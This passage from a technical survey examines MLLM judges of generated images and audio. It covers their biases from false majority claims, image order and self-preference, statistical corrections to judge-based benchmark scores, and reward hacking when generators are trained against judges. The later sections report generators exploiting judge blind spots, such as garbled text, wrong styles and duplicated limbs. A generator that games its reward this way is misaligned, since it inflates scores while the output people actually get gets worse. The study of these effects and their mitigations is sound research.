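Testing image judges this way is harder, because a change to the picture may make it worse. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) took 1,196 edited images and added 13 kinds of cue that shouldn't affect the grade. Some were statements in the instructions, such as a false claim about what other reviewers thought. Others were slight changes to the whole picture, small additions to it, or marks around the edited part. Human annotators and three models checked whether the requested edit was still intact. One of those models, Gemini-3.5-Flash, was also one of the judges being tested. The researchers left one cue out of their totals because it may have changed the edit.

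The judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and VIEScore running on GPT-4o. Each rated the images from 1 to 10 on how well the edit followed the instruction, the quality of the edit, and how well it preserved everything else. Their ratings varied even when they rated the same image again, by about one point on average for GPT-5.5 and about 1.4 for Gemini-3.5-Flash. Huang and colleagues therefore counted a cue as affecting a judge only if it changed the ratings by more than this variation.

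A false statement that earlier reviewers had liked the edit raised all three ratings for all five judges, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. This increase is smaller than the random variation in one of GPT-5.5's ratings, but averaging repeated ratings doesn't remove it.

False majorities had a larger effect when the judges chose between two edits. The judges' agreement with people rose by 4.2 to 25.5 points when they were told in their instructions that most people preferred the edit people had actually preferred, and fell by 19.2 to 28.6 points when they were told that most preferred the other one. The images and the human labels were the same in both cases. A benchmark that gave its judge other people's votes could therefore report high agreement that had little to do with the images.

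Adding a small unrelated object to the picture lowered the ratings more than any change to the whole image did. Part of this drop may be reasonable, since an extra object arguably means the rest of the picture wasn't preserved. Annotators judged only whether the requested edit was still intact, so the human check can't show whether the drop was reasonable. However, the object also lowered the instruction-following ratings by 0.6 to 1.0 points, which is harder to justify.

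Cues also tended to reduce agreement with people. Of the 34 statistically significant changes in the judges' correlations with human ratings, 33 were decreases. Marking the edited part of the picture had the most consistent effect, even though it shows the judge where to look. CIGEval's highlighting tools, by contrast, did seem to help GPT-4o. The difference may be that CIGEval's judge called the highlighting tools itself, whereas these judges received a marked picture as if it were the generator's output.

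Swapping the order of two edits reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's choices, compared with 10.5% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Gemini-3.5-Flash was the judge least affected by order, but its numerical ratings changed the most when the researchers added cues, so a judge that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on another.

### Whether judges weigh the same things as people

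A judge might also reach the same overall verdict as people while weighing different qualities. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson studied this in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (AAAI 2026). More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, visual defects, anatomy, composition, style, and whether the right objects were present. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, answered the same questions.

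GPT-4o's overall preferences had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with people's. People's overall preferences were strongly related to every attribute except the presence of the right objects, which mattered a good deal in Claude's preferences. GPT-4o's answers on the six attributes were almost unrelated to one another, whereas people who preferred one image's composition, for example, also tended to prefer its objects.

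Parthasarathy and colleagues take this as evidence that the models evaluate images differently from people. There are at least two other possible explanations. Someone who likes one image better may rate it higher on everything, which would make the attributes look more closely related than they are. GPT-4o's answers were also noisy, and noise weakens any correlation between them. This part of the study only compares ratings, without changing the images, so it can't rule out these explanations.

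A second part used images that differ in only one respect. For anatomy, the researchers rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with impossibly bent joints. The table shows how often each grader was right on three yes-or-no tasks, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Grader | Anatomy | Position of objects | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% |
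| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| Best model trained for the task | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% |

On anatomy, GPT-4o and Claude did little better than guessing, and they often called ordinary running or kicking poses impossible. Yet GPT-4o's anatomy ratings in the first part correlated at 0.40 with human ratings. It may have favored the image that looked better overall, which would usually have fewer deformed hands. The rendered bodies also look unlike most generated images, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the failure.

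### Whether judges favor their own family

Many benchmarks use a judge from a company whose generators they also grade. If the judge favors its own company's images, the ranking is unfair, and a high overall rate of agreement with human annotators could hide the bias.

So far, tests on images have found little sign that judges favor generators from their own developer. *VIF-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same images on a 10-point scale, and both judges ranked the generators in the same order. GPT-5 scored two OpenAI generators about 0.1 points lower than Gemini did, and two Qwen generators 0.2 to 0.3 points lower. Relative to Gemini, GPT-5 therefore favored the OpenAI generators by about 0.15 points, which is tiny compared with the gap of about 3 points between the OpenAI and Qwen generators.

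*MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced its judge, Gemini-3-Pro, with GPT-5.4. The same three generators, one from OpenAI and two from Google, stayed at the top, while three further down changed places. Both judges used checklists that came from Gemini, so any preference built into the questions would have remained. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) studied photos with artificial fog, rain, snow or darkness. GPT-4o accepted OpenAI's images about as often as the average judge did. Gemini accepted Google's images less often than the average judge, although it may simply have been a strict judge.

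Judges show a much clearer preference for their own model family's output when they grade text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 photos and then grade one another's captions. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's leniency and the quality of each writer's captions, all 12 models still favored their own. One likely reason is that a model gives high scores to text it assigns a high probability, including its own. This preference may not carry over to images, because the judge and the generator are usually different networks, even if one company made both.

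Judges also seem to favor their own work when it combines text and images. *EduIllustrate* (2026) tested illustrated explanations for students. GPT-5 scored its own explanations 20.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro did, and Gemini scored its own 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 ranked itself first, while Gemini ranked GPT-5 last. General leniency can't explain both differences, because each judge was more generous than the other only toward its own work. But with only two judges, the results can't show how much each one contributed to the differences.

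The image tests compared judges only with one another, so they could miss a preference that all the judges share. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges of text, has a stricter design that image researchers could copy. It measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the average excess for six control judges. If people chose those answers 50% of the time, the judge 62% and the control judges 54% on average, the own-family effect would be 8 points (12 minus 4). By this measure, GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points, and GPT-5 favored GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3.

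### Which remedies work

Researchers usually correct for order effects by asking the judge about each pair in both orders and keeping only the consistent answers. Huang and colleagues tested this on pairs of edits. The percentages for agreement with people cover only pairs on which the judge picked a winner.

| Judge | Agreement, one order | Agreement, both orders consistent | Pairs left with a winner |
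|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 89.0% | 81% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 88.5% | 91.4% | 77% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.8% | 92.8% | 79% |
| VIEScore with GPT-4o | 72.6% | 82.7% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49.9% | 36.7% | 31% |

Agreement rose for four judges, mostly because the rule discards doubtful pairs. GPT-5.5 gave about 78 right and 14 wrong answers per 100 pairs with a single order, and about 72 right and 9 wrong with the rule. The rule left less than a third of the pairs for Qwen3.5-Plus, and the model's answers on those were worse than guessing.

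Whether discarding inconsistent answers helps depends on the judge. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had small versions of Qwen3-VL choose the best of three or four images for 300 prompts about different cultures. The 4-billion-parameter version changed its choice on 60% of the prompts when the images were reordered. On prompts where it chose the same image in all three orders, its choices were much better than random, and on the rest they were slightly worse than random. Taking a majority vote over the three orders improved the results without dropping any prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version had almost no preference for a position, and discarding its inconsistent answers mostly threw away good choices.

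Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. Seo also kept only the prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with a second, weaker model. On those prompts, the larger judge's choices were worse than random, probably because both models preferred the first few images. Huang and colleagues combined their five judges by taking the median rating. This canceled the effect of naming the generator, which had pushed different judges in different directions. False praise and the small unrelated object still shifted the result.

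Testing a judge with several wordings, or with the image or audio removed, reveals problems but doesn't correct them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend publishing the results of all four of their tests alongside a judge's correlation. They measured how much the wording matters but didn't test whether averaging a judge's scores over several wordings brings them closer to the experts' scores.

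### Closed models

Nobody ran the four music tests on a closed model, so it is unclear whether Gemini, for example, would confuse quality with relevance as Qwen3-Omni did. The speech and image results suggest that closed models, with the clear exception of GPT-Audio, are less prone than open ones to picking by position, but that false labels and false majorities influence them too.

Some of the methods are also harder to apply to closed models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski computed each rating from the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5, which companies don't always provide. On MusicEval's test clips, Qwen2-Audio's correlation was 0.20 when its ratings were computed from the probabilities and almost zero when they were taken from the digit it wrote. Averaging over two orders, which improved Music Flamingo's choices, also requires the probabilities. A researcher without them can still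 swap the order, reword the question or leave out the clip, but the results will be coarser.

Huang and colleagues accessed the commercial models through an intermediary service that didn't identify the exact version of each model, so their results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash may not hold for later versions.

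## What judge errors do to a benchmark score and to training

Many benchmarks report the share of a generator's outputs that the judge passes. The judge's mistakes make this share differ from the one human annotators would report, by an amount that depends partly on how good the generator is. When developers also use a judge to train a generator, the generator produces more of the outputs that the judge wrongly passes.

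### From judge errors to a wrong score

An agreement rate combines two kinds of error that push a score in opposite directions. A judge's sensitivity *s* is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity *t* is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. If a generator's true success rate is *p*, the judge passes a share

$$q = s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)$$

of its outputs. The first term covers correct outputs that the judge recognizes, and the second covers incorrect ones that it lets through. Solving for *p* gives the corrected score:

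$$p = \frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity *s* of 0.95 and a specificity *t* of 0.90. A generator with a true rate of 0.70 gets a score of 0.665 + 0.030 = 0.695, which is almost right because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A generator with a true rate of 0.20 gets 0.190 + 0.080 = 0.270. The judge's errors multiply every gap between generators by *s* + *t* − 1, which is 0.85 here, so this gap shrinks from 50 points to 42.5 but the order stays the same.

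The ranking of two generators can change if the judge makes more errors on one generator's outputs than on the other's. In the next example, sensitivity is 0.95 for both generators, but the judge misses more of generator B's failures, perhaps because they are subtler.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Judge's score | 0.590 | 0.6125 |
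| Agreement with people | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The judge ranks B first, although A is better by 5 points and the average agreement is about 92%. Many reported agreement rates for closed questions are no higher, and few papers report them separately for each generator.

### Correcting the score with human labels

The correction requires *s* and *t*, which researchers can estimate by having people label some of the outputs the judge graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for judges of text and derives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both the judge's score and the human sample. The formula comes from medical screening, where it dates to 1978.

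Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It takes the judge's score on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labeled sample. With *h* for the human label and *g* for the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) on *m* labeled outputs,

$$\hat{p} = q + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(h_j - g_j)$$

If people pass 40 of 200 labeled images (20%) and the judge passes 54 (27%), the judge's score is 7 points too high, so the corrected score is 20%.

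The table applies both methods to the two generators from the first example. The variance formulas come from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and from Lee and colleagues. The judge grades 2,000 images from each generator, plus another 200 that people also label. The margins are for 95% intervals.

| Method | True rate 70% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
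| Judge's score, uncorrected | 69.5% ± 2.0 | 27.0% ± 1.9 |
| Correction with *s* and *t* | 70.0% ± 4.7 | 20.0% ± 5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70.0% ± 4.1 | 20.0% ± 4.5 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 70.0% ± 6.4 | 20.0% ± 5.5 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but for the weaker generator it excludes the true rate by a wide margin. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the uncorrected interval also almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected one did about 95% of the time.

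For the weaker generator, correcting with *s* and *t* is hardly better than using the 200 labels alone. With a poor judge, it can be worse. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction beats using the labels alone. Under this condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both, even if it can grade unlimited outputs. At 90%, the correction helps only for true rates between 17% and 83%.

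GenOlympiad's judge has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 98%, so it easily meets this condition for most generators. A judge that picks the better of two images 75% of the time does not meet it. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none met it.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction with *s* and *t*. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, so with a useless judge it uses only the human labels. In the example, the refined version's margin would be about 3.8 points for both generators. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) narrows the intervals further by correcting groups of items separately. That would suit image benchmarks, since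 a judge may be good at grading colors and bad at grading positions.

### Whether the errors carry over

Both methods assume that what the labeled sample shows about the judge also holds for the outputs being scored, but they differ in what has to stay the same between the two.

The correction with *s* and *t* assumes that the judge is as likely to pass a correct output, and as likely to reject an incorrect one, in the labeled sample as in the new outputs, though the share of correct outputs may differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between judge and human to be the same in both, which random sampling from the scored outputs ensures. Suppose a researcher labels only images from the 70% generator, where the judge's score is half a point too low, and then adds half a point to the judge's score for the 20% generator. The resulting estimate is 27.5%, while the correction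 with *s* and *t* would still give 20%.

That advantage disappears when the judge's error rates differ between generators. With the rates measured on generator A, the formula correctly gives A 0.60 but gives B (0.6125 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.625, so B still appears better, by slightly more than before. In general, applying one pair of error rates to two generators divides the gap between their scores by *s* + *t* − 1. This can't change which generator is ahead as long as the judge is better than chance.

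Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in text. Mistral Large graded biology answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's *s* + *t* − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

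Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval of −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these rates are low or differ a lot.

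Comparing generators on separate samples requires more labels. For generators A and B, with 2,000 judged images and 200 labeled ones each, prediction-powered inference would have a margin of error of about 6.4 points on the difference, which is more than A's lead of 5. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take around 400 labels per generator, though using the same prompts for both might lower that number.

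These methods also treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule. This is reasonable for counting the dogs in an image, but when annotators choose which image they prefer, the corrected score estimates how one group of annotators would have voted, and a different group might give a different result.

### What training does to the judge

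A judge's scores can serve as the reward for training a generator. The generator makes several outputs for each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of output, training makes that kind more common too.

Suppose a generator is right half the time, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. Of 1,000 outputs, the judge passes 475 correct ones and 50 incorrect ones. If training worked perfectly, the generator would then make only outputs like those 525:

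| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 90.5% |
| Judge's score | 52.5% | 100% |
| Specificity | 90% | 0% |
| Agreement with people | 92.5% | 90.5% |

Training has helped a great deal, but the judge now passes all the remaining failures. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives (1.00 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85 = 106%, which is impossible. Further training against this judge can't remove those failures, because it rewards them the same as correct outputs.

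Real training can go worse than this. A generator may start producing a kind of failure that was too rare to show up when researchers tested the judge. If the judge rates such failures highly, the true success rate can fall while the score rises. This is known as reward hacking.

### Image generators trained against judges

The best evidence that uses human votes comes from Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev with several rewards at once. One came from a preference model trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena website. For another, the VLM Qwen3.6-27B answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the prompt. A third penalized unrequested additions, but only for prompts that left little room for them.

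In blind votes on Arena, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1202 after training. A 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, or 57% to 62% if the published margins are 95% intervals. The table compares this win rate with how often two judges preferred the trained generator to the original.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Implied by human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
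| Preference model only | 50.7% | 41.7% | – |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% | – |
| Preference model and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% | – |
| The same, with the penalty for additions | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58% |
| Final model | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60% |

Gemini's figures for the last two rows are higher than the votes suggest. One reason may be that Ban and colleagues saved five versions of the generator during each training run and kept the one Gemini scored highest. The votes are also not a fully independent test, because the preference model was trained on earlier votes from the same site.

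Training on the preference model alone produced no clear gain. The preference model's score kept rising, but Gemini's ratings of how well the images followed their prompts kept falling, while its ratings of their appearance did not decline. With the checklist alone, images lost detail and sometimes the requested style. These comparisons rely on the two judges, because people voted only on the last two versions in the table.

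Ban and colleagues inspected 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it made photorealistic pictures when the prompt called for another style, such as storybook illustration. During training, they had a VLM check for both exploits and canceled any positive preference reward for images that showed them, without giving extra reward to images that avoided them. When they rewarded avoidance instead, Gemini chose the result over the original generator only 52.6% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the cancellation rule.

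The same approach helped a second generator, Ideogram 4, much less. Its rating in the human votes rose by about 20 points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons.

### Sound generators trained against judges

*Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AQAScore, computed with Qwen2.5-Omni, as the reward for training an audio generator. The generator made 24 clips for each prompt, and training favored those that scored above the group's average.

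Ten audio experts used a 1-to-5 scale to rate clips generated before and after training. Average overall quality rose from 3.44 to 3.86, and average relevance rose from 3.37 to 3.83. The gains are substantial, but the experts rated only ten clips per system, so a few unusually good clips could account for much of them.

The reward's correlation with listeners' relevance ratings on the PAM clips was only about 0.59, so a judge evidently doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful in training. The written ratings that Lin and colleagues got from the same model would probably be a much worse reward, since they were almost unrelated to listeners' ratings on RELATE.

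The *Resonate* experiments also included a version trained on CLAPScore, which people didn't rate. Each reward improved the other's score as well:

| Training reward | CLAPScore | AQAScore with Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.651 |
| CLAPScore | 0.479 | 0.711 |
| AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.476 | 0.737 |

The AQAScore rose by 0.06, which should not have happened if training had only exploited weaknesses specific to CLAP. At least some of the improvement therefore seems real, unless both judges overrate the same clips.

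Music researchers have used similar rewards. *DRAGON* (2025) reports that training a music generator on CLAPScore can improve overall quality as well as the match with the prompt. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) adds a separate reward for production quality, which seems prudent because CLAPScore mainly measures relevance.

### Checking with a second judge

Researchers often check a trained generator with a judge they did not use in training. In the earlier example, 9.5% of the trained generator's outputs are wrong, and the original judge passes all of them. A second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would pass only a tenth of those failures. It would give the generator a score of 86.9%, and correcting for that judge's error rates would give the true rate of 90.5%.

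If the second judge instead passed 80% of those failures, it would give a score of 93.6% and the corrected figure would be 98.3%, so the check would miss most of the problem. Measuring the second judge's agreement with people before training wouldn't reveal this, because the outputs that both judges misgraded were then a small share of the total.

Several results suggest that judges often make the same mistakes. GenOlympiad's three judges agreed with one another more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of the generator Janus-Pro, one with a human-preference score, one with an object detector, one with a VLM judge, and one with the first two combined. All four produced bent rackets, duplicated limbs and similar defects.

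Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images in which people had found such defects in only one image. Eight existing judges preferred the clean image between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Combining judges can't remove a defect that none of them penalizes. A VLM with instructions tuned on about 200 labeled images preferred the clean image 80% of the time, and adding it to the rewards reduced the defects.

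A second judge can also miss the problem. GPT-4o's realism rating for the smaller version of Janus-Pro rose from 0.36 to 0.45 after training on the preference score, although Hong and colleagues found the trained model's images oversaturated and distorted. For the larger version, the rating fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

Sometimes a benchmark misses a flaw because its questions don't cover it. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a VLM corrected failed images by rewriting their prompts, and the generator learned from the rewritten versions. To test for side effects, the researchers told the VLM to add warm sunset light to every rewrite. With two common training methods, the share of sunset images rose from about 2% to more than 80%. The Soft-TIFA score of one generator, Qwen-Image, still rose from 31.8 to 37.6, because none of the Soft-TIFA questions penalize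 unrequested lighting. A VLM from another family counted the sunsets only because the researchers had asked it to look for them.

Judges can also disagree about whether training helped. After Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram 4 with the preference model, the checklist and a reward for correct lettering, Gemini chose the trained version over the original 40.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 57.9% of the time. At least one judge must be wrong about people's preferences, but only human votes could show which, and nobody collected any for that version.

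Human labels from before training can't establish the true pass rate after training either, because they cover different outputs, so the sample has to come from the trained generator. In the example where the judge passes everything, 200 such labels would give an estimate of 90.5%, give or take 4 points. Prediction-powered inference would give exactly the same estimate, because a judge that passes every output adds no information to the human labels.
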